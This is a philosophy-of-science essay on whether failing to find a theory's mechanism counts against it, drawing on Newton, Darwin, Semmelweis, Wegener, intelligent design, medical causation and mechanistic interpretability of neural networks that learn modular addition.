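Critics often say that people have looked for a theory's mechanism and failed to find it. To see how much this matters, suppose someone gives a theory a probability of 0.5 before the search. If the theory is false, there is a 0.9 chance that the search will find nothing. (The figure isn't 1 because a search can turn up something that only looks like the mechanism.) If the theory is true, the chance of finding nothing depends on the tools. With weak tools it might be 0.6, and after a failed search the theory's probability is

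(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

| Search | Chance of finding nothing if the theory is true | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tools | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Strong tools | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

If no one searches for the mechanism, the probability stays at 0.5. Failing to find it counts against a theory only to the extent that the search was likely to succeed if the theory were true. Hodgkin and Huxley's electrical measurements were poorly suited to finding the molecular mechanism, but the 1964 measurements of the pigments in human cones were a strong test for three receptors.

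Defenders of a theory can't dismiss a weak search completely, though. Finding the mechanism with the weak tools would have raised the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, so failing to find it has to lower it somewhat. Three independent failures would lower it to about 0.23. But failures with the same tools are rarely independent. If an instrument can't detect this kind of mechanism at all, a hundred failures with it provide no more evidence than one.

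### Where the numbers come from

The biggest weakness of these calculations is that someone has to estimate the numbers that go into them. The power of a search is the easiest to estimate, because researchers can test their tools on cases where they already know the answer. If an electrician fails to find the thermostat in six out of ten rooms that have one, 0.6 is a reasonable estimate of his chance of missing the next one, though that one may be harder to find. The chance that a search will find nothing if the theory is false is much harder to estimate, because "false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

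The starting probability of 0.5 often just means that one doesn't know, but the contrast between strong and weak tools doesn't depend much on it. A starting probability of 0.8 falls to about 0.18 after a failed search with strong tools, but only to 0.73 after one with weak tools.

The comparison between the two theories is more fragile because it treats the twenty outcomes as independent, and outcomes often have a common source. Suppose the other fifteen are five separate results, each reported three times. Then twelve out of fifteen becomes four out of five, and the evidence favours the detailed theory by about 1.5 to 1 instead of the broad theory by 3.5 to 1. Broad theories also rarely come with a figure such as 0.7. If their supporters choose the figure after seeing the results, they can choose one that makes the theory look good, and this makes the theory easy to vary.

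Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, rejects the idea that theories have probabilities. In his view, an unexpected result only makes a theory problematic, and the theory is refuted when it is no longer a good explanation and a rival explains the same things well. When an experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, nobody found a good explanation involving new laws of physics, and the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

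By this standard, a missing mechanism can't refute a theory that has no good rival. Deutsch's approach avoids made-up figures, but it gives little help in deciding how much to rely on a problematic theory with no rival. It does usefully require the theory's defenders to explain why a failed search for the mechanism doesn't matter. If they think the tools were too weak to find it, they have to say why, and other people can then test that explanation.

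## Historical theories that lacked a mechanism

People who defend a theory without a mechanism often point out that Newton, Darwin and Wegener didn't have one either. This is partly true, but each of their theories was missing something different, and some critics had a better case than others.

### Newton's gravity

In the *Principia* (1687), Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other. In modern notation, the force is

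F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so it should accelerate towards the Earth 60² = 3,600 times less. The apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, which gives 0.0027 for the moon, and the size and period of the moon's orbit give the same figure. With the same law, Newton could account for the orbits of the planets, the paths of comets and the tides. But he did not say how one body could pull another across empty space.

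Many natural philosophers thought that bodies could act on each other only by contact. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz complained that Newton's attraction was either a perpetual miracle or an "occult quality", a hidden power like the one Molière's doctors used to explain why opium causes sleep. Newton replied in the second edition of the *Principia* (1713) that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity and would not invent one. He said it was enough that gravity existed and followed the laws he had given. In the *Opticks* he added that gravity itself was manifest and only its cause was occult. This is a good answer to the comparison with opium, because Newton, unlike the doctors, could calculate the moon's motion from the fall of an apple.

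Newton's rivals did have a mechanism. René Descartes had proposed that a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets round the sun, and Leibniz published his own version in 1689. But the whirlpools fitted the facts badly. A planet four times as far from the sun as another takes eight times as long to orbit it, but Newton calculated that it would take sixteen times as long in a fluid stirred by a spinning sphere. Comets also crossed the supposed whirlpools in every direction without being swept along.

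Newton's theory of gravity won acceptance without an explanation of what causes gravity, which nobody in the eighteenth century could have found. Newton had predicted that the Earth is flattened at the poles, and French expeditions to Lapland and Peru confirmed this. Alexis Clairaut used Newton's law to predict that Halley's comet would pass closest to the sun in April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March.

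Leibniz was right that Newton's theory was missing something. Newton himself wrote in 1693 that it was absurd to suppose that one body could act on a distant one with nothing in between. In 1915 Albert Einstein replaced the force with the curvature of space and time, in which changes spread at the speed of light instead of instantly. His theory also accounts for a small part of the motion of Mercury's orbit that Newton's law leaves unexplained. But astronomers had no good reason to wait two centuries for an explanation of gravity before using Newton's law.

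### Darwin and heredity

Charles Darwin described a mechanism for evolution in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Individuals vary, some variations help them survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit those variations. But he had no account of how inheritance works, and he admitted that its laws were "quite unknown".

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin attacked this gap in a review of 1867. Like most people at the time, he assumed that offspring are a blend of their parents. Suppose one animal is born with an unusual advantage and mates with an ordinary one. Their offspring have half the advantage, the next generation has a quarter, and after ten generations less than a thousandth is left. Selection has almost nothing to work on by then. The statistician Ronald Fisher later put the problem more generally. If parents with trait values X and Y mate at random and each offspring is their average,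 then

Var((X + Y)/2) = ½ Var(X),

so blending removes half the variation in every generation.

Jenkin's objection was much better than the complaint that Darwin had no mechanism of heredity. He argued that blending, which was how people then understood heredity, would stop selection from working, so the theory appeared to fail even the modest demand that some mechanism be possible. He did not need to supply his own account of heredity, because blending is no problem if species never change very much, as he believed.

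Darwin's reply was weak. He put more weight on small differences shared by many individuals, and in 1868 he proposed a mechanism called pangenesis. He suggested that each part of the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. His cousin Francis Galton tested this by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, and in 1871 he reported no effect on their offspring. Darwin answered that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood. Pangenesis was wrong, but the theory of natural selection had never depended on it.

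Gregor Mendel had already published the detail Darwin needed, in an 1866 report on crossing purple-flowered peas with white-flowered ones. All the offspring were purple, but when he let these fertilise themselves, the next generation had 705 purple plants and 224 white ones. The white was undiluted, so whatever caused it had passed through the purple generation intact. If an advantage is inherited in this way, fewer animals may carry it at first, but it doesn't fade. Biologists took little notice of Mendel until 1900, and Fisher and others didn't finish working out the mathematics of selection on this basis until about 1930.

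In the meantime, most biologists accepted from the evidence of fossils, anatomy and geography that species have common ancestors, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause of change. This was reasonable, because natural selection works only if variations persist across generations, while species such as bats and whales can share an ancestor however heredity works.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

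In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in one and midwives in the other, and which clinic a woman entered depended on the day of the week. Far more mothers died in the doctors' clinic, mostly of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth.

| Year | Deaths in the doctors' clinic | Deaths in the midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 mothers (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
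| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,319 (1.3%) |

Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the doctors' clinic, found the clue in March 1847, when a colleague died after a student's knife pricked him during an autopsy. The colleague's body showed the same changes as those of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the dissecting room. In mid-May he had them start washing their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime. The death rate in the clinic was 18.3 per cent in April, 12.2 per cent in May, 2.2 per cent in June and 1.2 per cent in July. The midwives' clinic also improved after 1846, so washing may not account for the whole fall, but the gap between the clinics disappeared.

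Semmelweis had a mechanism sketch. He could say how the harmful matter reached the mothers, but not what it was or how so little of it could kill. Doctors who blamed bad air or the weather couldn't identify the harmful agent either, and they also had to explain why it harmed more women in one clinic than in another at the same hospital. Scientists had no tools for connecting a particular microbe with a disease until the 1870s. Louis Pasteur identified the microbe in women with childbed fever in 1879, fourteen years after Semmelweis died.

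The missing mechanism was only one reason for the resistance. Semmelweis did not publish his full account until 1861, and by then he was claiming that decaying organic matter caused every case of the disease, which critics had some reason to doubt. But washing hands took little effort. Doctors needed to know only that it worked, and they had more than enough evidence of that to meet Hill's standard for acting.

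### Wegener and the moving continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, published his theory of continental drift in a book in 1915. It explained why distant continents have matching coastlines and similar rocks and fossils, and why their climates have changed. Fossils suggested that land had once connected the continents, and many geologists supposed that this land had sunk to become ocean floor. But measurements of gravity showed that continents float on denser material beneath them, so they could not simply sink. Wegener's theory fit both the fossils and the gravity measurements, because it held that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart.

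Wegener had trouble saying what moved the continents. According to the Linda Hall Library, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys gave the theory one paragraph in an appendix to his 1924 book and called it "impossible", because a small force cannot push a continent across the sea floor. Wegener had suggested, among other things, that tides in the body of the Earth dragged the continents westwards. In *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, the British geologist Arthur Holmes reported calculations by Jeffreys and another scientist that the tidal force would have to be ten thousand million times stronger to do this, and that a force that strong would stop the Earth from rotating.

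These calculations ruled out the tides as the cause of drift, but other forces might have produced it. Holmes suggested that radioactive heat would set up slow currents in the layer beneath the crust. These currents would rise under the mid-ocean ridges, sink at the ocean deeps, and carry the continents along like a conveyor belt. Critics had objected that earthquake waves travel through this layer as if it were rigid. Holmes answered that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a steady push.

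The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says it is false that geologists rejected drift because it had no mechanism. That is the usual explanation, and Strom, in *More Myth of Mechanism*, a letter to *The Scientist*, calls the rejection the worst example of such thinking holding back science. But scientists in several countries debated possible mechanisms in detail. Besides Holmes's currents, the American Reginald Daly proposed that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer, and the Irish geologist John Joly proposed that radioactive heat melts the layer from time to time and frees the continents to move. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, yet opposition in the United States hardly weakened.

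Oreskes gives three other reasons for the American hostility:

- American geologists believed that good scientists weigh several hypotheses and keep their theories modest. Wegener's seemed too large, too unifying and too ambitious.
- They had predicted surface measurements across the United States very precisely by assuming that differences in the density of the crust hold mountains up. If continents had moved, the pressure would have created differences in thickness that didn't fit this assumption.
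- They interpreted the past by the present, for example by inferring an ancient climate from fossil animals. If continents moved, land in the tropics might not have tropical animals, and such inferences became unsafe.

Wegener's theory of continental drift explained a wide range of facts, and this counted against it, though later geologists admired the same quality in plate tectonics. Many American geologists preferred the theory that narrow strips of land like the Isthmus of Panama had once joined the continents and then sunk. There was no evidence for these strips except the fossils they were meant to explain.

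That preference is hard to reconcile with a high standard of evidence, so it supports Oreskes. Her case is less conclusive if the complaint was that nobody had shown a mechanism at work. Holmes's currents were only a how-possibly model, because nobody in the 1930s could observe the layer beneath the crust or had a good map of the ocean floor. A geologist could fairly have said that the cause was unproven, but not if he also believed in vanished strips of land.

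New evidence that the continents had moved decided the question. In the 1950s British geophysicists studied the magnetism that rocks acquire when they form, and found that the rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. Either the poles or the continents could have shifted, but by the end of the decade comparisons between India and Australia indicated that the continents had. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and proposed that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards.

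Others worked out how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so spreading rock should record the reversals as parallel stripes on the sea floor. If each side moves three centimetres a year, a reversal a million years ago should appear thirty kilometres from the ridge in both directions. By 1966, magnetic surveys had confirmed the stripes. Geologists accepted plate tectonics over the next few years, although in the 1970s they were still working out how much each force contributes to moving the plates.

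### The theories nobody remembers

All four of these theories are famous because they turned out to be largely right, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose scientists proposed a hundred theories without mechanisms, ten of them were true, and historians wrote about eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. Someone who read their books would find that eight out of twelve such theories were true, when the real figure was one in ten.

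These cases show that a theory can lack a mechanism and still be right, but they don't show how often that happens. Homeopaths can also say that nobody has yet found out how their remedies work, but chemistry seems to rule out any mechanism. A common homeopathic dilution is one part in a hundred, repeated thirty times, which makes one part in 10⁶⁰ and leaves no molecule of the original substance in the bottle.

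### Intelligent design

Supporters of intelligent design (ID) hold that an intelligent designer made certain features of living things. One of its best-known supporters, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, rejected the demand for a mechanism. In a September 2002 online forum discussion about genetic algorithms, he said that a critic was asking him to give as much detail about possible causes as the critic could give for evolution. He replied that "it's not ID's task to match your pathetic level of detail", according to *ID in their own words* (2005), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog run by opponents of intelligent design.

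Dembski's reason for not giving a detailed pathway was that if a designer intervened, there might be no chain of small steps to describe. But The Panda's Thumb points out that supporters of intelligent design complain when biologists can't give a detailed pathway for the evolution of some organ. They can't fairly demand that detail from biologists while exempting their own theory.

Even so, the lack of a mechanism is not what is most wrong with intelligent design. One of Dembski's own examples shows why. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey, had to decide whose names came first on the ballot, which gave that party an advantage. He said he drew lots fairly, but the Democrats came first in 40 elections out of 41. With fair draws, the chance of a result at least that favourable to them is

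42 / 2⁴¹,

or about one in 52 billion. Nobody needs to know how he cheated to conclude that he did.

Fitelson, Stephens and Sober explain in *How Not to Detect Design* that the inference works because the hypothesis of cheating predicts that a Democrat who rigged the order would put his own party first nearly every time. Dembski had proposed accepting design once chance and natural regularity are ruled out, without asking what design predicts. For living things, design makes no clear prediction, because the theory does not specify the designer's aims or abilities.

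Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, argues that testing a theory usually means comparing it with a rival that predicts different observations. The claim that an intelligent designer made the vertebrate eye implies that vertebrates have eyes, but so does every rival theory. Predicting anything more requires assumptions about what the designer wanted. Physicists also need assumptions beyond the laws of optics to predict an eclipse, but they have independent evidence of where the sun, moon and Earth are. Nobody has independent evidence of what the designer wanted, and a leading intelligent design textbook says that science cannot identify the designer.

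This also weakens a popular argument against intelligent design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a competent designer would have given pandas something better than the crude spur of bone they use to strip bamboo. Sober answers that Gould doesn't know what the designer wanted either, so he can't say what it would have made.

Some supporters of intelligent design try to test it by looking for things evolution can't produce. The biochemist Michael Behe argues that evolution can't produce systems that stop working when any part is removed. Sober replies that we can't infer what intelligent design predicts from what evolutionary theory predicts. He also doubts Behe's claim about evolution. A horse can't run if it loses a leg, but its ancestors did not evolve legs one at a time, since a single set of genes controls the development of all four.

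Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, a chapter for a book that Dembski is co-editing, makes the argument more formal. Let T be a theory, A the background assumptions and O a possible observation. T says something about the world that we could observe only if, for some O,

Pr(O given T and A) ≠ Pr(O given A).

Intelligent design fails this test, because for any designer who would probably have produced O, one can describe another who probably would not have. Combining it with a testable theory doesn't make intelligent design itself testable. "A designer exists, and cats have holes in their fur where their eyes are" is testable, but only because the claim about cats is. Lutz advises supporters to specify the designer, which could give them a testable theory, though quite possibly a false one.

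*Where the design argument goes wrong* disputes the claim that intelligent design is untestable. It objects that Sober's rule about extra assumptions would exclude everyday reasoning that is clearly sound, and holds that the design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence and doesn't unify what we know. The objection has some force, since an archaeologist may work out what a strange tool was for by examining it, but she already knows a good deal about people. If supporters of intelligent design assume that the designer thinks like an engineer, Gould's panda becomes a problem for them again. Either way, a description of how the designer works would help only if it led people to expect one observation rather than another. Newton's theory also lacked a mechanism, but astronomers could use it to predict when the comet would appear.

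### Evidence of mechanisms in medicine

Some philosophers defend a general demand for mechanism in medicine. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed one version, the Russo–Williamson thesis, in 2007. In *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, Williamson says that to establish that one thing causes another, one normally has to establish both that the two are suitably correlated and that some mechanism can account for the correlation.

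The main argument for the thesis is that a correlation can arise by chance, from a biased study, or because something else causes both variables. Evidence of a mechanism helps to rule these out. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) object to evidence-based medicine ranking such evidence below the results of statistical trials. They think the two complement each other.

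Supporters of the Russo–Williamson thesis have used Semmelweis as an example. They say that nobody had established that handwashing prevents childbed fever until someone had also established a mechanism. Wilde (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* that the philosopher Alex Broadbent disagrees, because he thinks the evidence from the wards had already established that handwashing prevents the disease.

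Smoking is a clearer counterexample. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether something else might cause both smoking and lung cancer, and concluded that smoking causes the disease. It suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. By 1976 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto could reasonably say that they had established the link, although the mechanism was still only plausible.

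Defenders of the thesis can reply that the case was not yet established, or that the studies of smokers had themselves established that a mechanism existed. Wilde finds neither reply convincing. The philosopher Donald Gillies instead weakens the thesis to require only a plausible mechanism, meaning one that existing scientific knowledge supports, even if nobody has tested it. By 1976 scientists knew that some chemicals cause tumours, and that smoke contains many chemicals, some of which were likely to reach the lungs.

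Wilde thinks this creates a problem for Gillies. Russo and Williamson hold that a causal claim in medicine explains an illness in terms of a real mechanism. If so, the claim implies that a mechanism exists, and it seems odd to say that doctors had established the claim but not that a mechanism exists. His solution is to distinguish what doctors need to establish a causal claim from what they can conclude afterwards. A plausible mechanism may be enough to establish that smoking causes cancer, and doctors can then conclude that some mechanism exists.

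This seems right, and it gives little support to a critic who demands mechanistic detail. Even the original thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of it. Doctors could blame soot for the chimney sweeps' cancers long before research identified benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot, as a cause.

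## Mechanistic and functional explanations of trained neural networks

Newton and Darwin couldn't supply the missing mechanism because nobody could observe it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can observe everything in a network and often still don't know how it works. A network is a long calculation that turns some numbers (representing words or pixels, for example) into others. The calculation depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network may have hundreds of billions of them. Engineers choose the form of the calculation but not the weights, which usually start out random. A training program then repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors on a set of examples. The result is an opaque learned system, meaning that nobody can tell how it works from its design.

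Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the real obstacle is complexity, since researchers can record every weight and every intermediate result. Researchers can therefore already give a complete description of the mechanism, the most a critic could demand, by supplying the file of weights and the program that runs it. Anyone can use these to predict the network's output exactly, but hardly anyone would call them an explanation. This supports Craver's suspicion that a complete description would be useless to people with ordinary memories. Bradley would have to say that it is an excellent explanation for anyone with enough time.

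### What researchers look for inside a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that are:

- model-level, so they explain the network itself and not the larger product around it, which may include search tools or several networks working together;
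- ontic, so they refer to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, so they trace how the network's parts produce the output, step by step and without gaps; and
- falsifiable, so some possible observation would show that they are wrong.

The third condition excludes correlations, general laws and explanations by purpose. Taken literally, "without gaps" would also exclude every mechanism sketch. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its use. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

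They also claim that networks contain explanations, which researchers can extract. A network that answers new questions correctly must have learned some regularity in its training examples, so it has an internal structure that someone could describe more briefly than by listing all its answers. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, to the extent that its steps match the network's own intermediate steps. This is stricter than requiring the explanation to give the same answers as the network. For example, one child may know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56, while another counts up in eights. An explanation that fits both children's answers may describe only one child's method.

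A network, like a thermostat, seems to contain a mechanism that people can explain, rather than an explanation. But the argument works equally well with the word "mechanism". Its real limits are that a network may have memorised some answers and that people may not be able to understand the structure they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the first limit. They call the assumption that people can understand the structure the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and present it as a conjecture.

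Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety depends on explanations of this kind. One of their examples is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. A tool that highlights the important part of an image would pick out the label, but it wouldn't show why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport weapons scanner might have a similar weakness that testing would miss, because nobody can test it on every possible bag.

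The example shows that knowing how a network is organised can help people foresee its failures. It gives less support to Kästner and Crook's further claim that safety requires an explanation of how the whole system works. Someone could foresee this mistake knowing only that CLIP treats a word much like a picture of the thing it names. A few well-chosen tests with labels might have suggested that too. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the related point that behaviour in unusual cases and patterns of breakdown are evidence about the mechanism.

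Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that a network has one true set of parts. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as many signals, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each signal stands for one concept. But changing the autoencoder's settings may split one signal into several finer ones, which many people consider a defect of the method. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

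### A network that adds

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) describes the search for a network's mechanism in three steps. Researchers break the network's behaviour into simpler operations (decomposition), find the components that carry them out (localisation), and check that those components together produce the behaviour (recomposition). In the well-known paper *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer, the type of network used in language models.

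They trained it to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and they used 30 per cent of them for training. The network soon got those pairs right but did badly on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

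The network adds in four steps:

1. It turns each number into waves. For a frequency w, it represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so counting from 0 to 113 moves the point exactly k times round the circle. The network mainly uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

2. It combines the waves for a and b to get the point for their sum:

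   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. It adds up the scores for the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

With k = 14, for example, 100 is 0.389 of a turn round the circle and 20 is 0.478 of a turn. These add up to 0.867 of a turn, which is also the position of 7. The network never has to divide by 113, because 120 and 7 are the same point on the circle.

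Step 3 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and every other answer a lower score. But with a single frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6, because an answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

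Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network worked this way. They identified ten combinations of its neurons that should carry the waves for a + b, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. The predicted waves accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in each combination. A formula with one term per frequency accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in all 1.4 million output scores. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than the original network. So the five frequencies are difference-makers, and the account passes Kaplan and Craver's test, since its variables correspond to activity inside the network and its equations to causal relations there. The account leaves out the individual weights, but they aren't needed to explain how the network adds.

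Knowing the mechanism also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and found that the circuit for adding had formed gradually before the jump in accuracy, which came while training was removing the memorised answers.

That still doesn't explain why training favoured one circuit over the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests that the circuit for adding is more efficient, because it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, and training penalises large weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanation non-ontic, since efficiency is a hypothesised quantity and not a part of the network. But explaining why the network stopped relying on memory requires comparing the two circuits' efficiency. If the comparison is right, leaving out the parts doesn't make the explanation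 worse, though it may fall outside mechanistic interpretability as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found. In some networks they fixed the attention layer, which normally controls how a transformer combines information about its inputs. These networks seemed to add by a different procedure, which the researchers called the "Pizza".

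A Pizza network also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The coordinates of this midpoint are

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. If someone cuts the circle into slices like a pizza, the slice that contains the midpoint gives the answer. Its distance from the centre depends on a − b. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. For example, on an ordinary clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

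The two procedures therefore predict different scores. For a candidate answer c they are

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

Zhong and colleagues tested this by taking one of the networks with fixed attention and restricting it to a single circle. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. This looked like multiple realisation in a very simple system, since the training examples were the same and only the network's design had changed.

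### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both procedures are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number below 91 on both lists.

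This method needs a number with smaller factors, such as 91, but 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues say the networks use an approximate version. Each frequency favours a group of answers close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one all the frequencies favour.

This account explains more than the Clock or the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues used it to predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to their formula, when the modulus is 113, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer will beat every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. When the modulus is a million, twelve are enough. They found logarithmic growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. They don't know why some designs use far more frequencies, and they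 ask whether such networks learn something that researchers have missed.

Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) and denied that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits. They examined the neurons just after the attention layer in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each supposed kind. In both networks, the neurons for one frequency had the pattern that comes from adding the two points, as in the Pizza. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

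These are different kinds of disagreement with Zhong and colleagues. The abstract algorithm is a functional explanation, and it could be right even if the Clock and the Pizza are as different as they first seemed. It explains why so many networks need only a few frequencies, but we need the Pizza formula to explain why a particular network does badly on numbers from opposite sides of a circle. A more abstract description can't settle whether Clock networks exist, because that depends on what happens inside the networks. Zhong and colleagues found that their two networks' scores depended on a − b to very different degrees, so anyone who says that both use the same algorithm has to account for that difference.

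An abstract description can help researchers find a mechanism, as a recent study of neural networks that multiply modulo a prime shows. These networks had seemed to use a dense mixture of nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which the numbers were analysed. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents around a circle. The first analysis was therefore weak evidence that no tidy mechanism existed.

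### A theory of learning without circuits

Nobody has traced the workings of a large language model as completely as those of the network that adds. Simon and colleagues think researchers can explain a good deal about large networks without such a complete account. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would describe how training changes a network in terms of broad quantities such as its average error. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect each field to contribute to the other.

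Their best-known evidence is that a large network's error on new examples falls according to a power law as the network grows. If the exponent were −0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in size would reduce the error to 10^(−0.1), or about 79 per cent, of its previous value. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computing power. But Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the error follows a power law, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponent in realistic cases. So for now, these laws are phenomenal models that apply very widely.

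Another of their examples does explain something. Training works like walking downhill in a landscape where height represents error, and the learning rate η sets the size of the steps. Researchers found that the sharpest curvature of the landscape around the network rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, and then stays near that value. To see why 2/η matters, consider a valley with curvature s, where the height is ½sx² at a distance x from the lowest point. One step of training moves the network from x to

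x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x.

If η is 0.1, the critical curvature is 20. Each step overshoots from x to −0.9x when the curvature s is 19, so the swings shrink, and to −1.1x when s is 21, so they grow. Later work showed that in a real network, growing swings push the weights back towards regions of lower curvature.

This explanation doesn't mention any circuits, but we can use it to predict the effect of changing the learning rate, and experiments on three kinds of network agree with the prediction. Simon and colleagues say there is still no adequate explanation of why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks.

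The network that adds also shows where such a theory can fail. One of the regularities Simon and colleagues list is neural collapse. When a network learns to sort examples into classes, its internal representations of the classes tend to end up equally far apart. For 113 classes this takes 112 dimensions. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition repeatedly arrange the possible answers in a circle, which takes only two. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or specially constructed cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple theory. That is reasonable if they can say in advance which cases those are. If they can't, the exceptions become a way to excuse failed predictions, as they did for supporters of self-organised criticality.

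Even a successful theory of learning would probably not explain why CLIP mistakes a labelled apple for a phone. Explaining that error requires knowing what this particular network learned, which a theory of how curvature changes during training does not describe.

### Explaining what a system is trying to do

People also explain what an AI system does by citing its aims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations by purpose telic, and give the example that the heart is there to pump blood. They exclude such explanations from mechanistic interpretability, but they don't think explanations outside the field are useless. They also recognise that explaining a network may not be enough to explain a system built from it, especially if several such systems work together, just as someone who studied one bird closely might still not understand how a flock moves.

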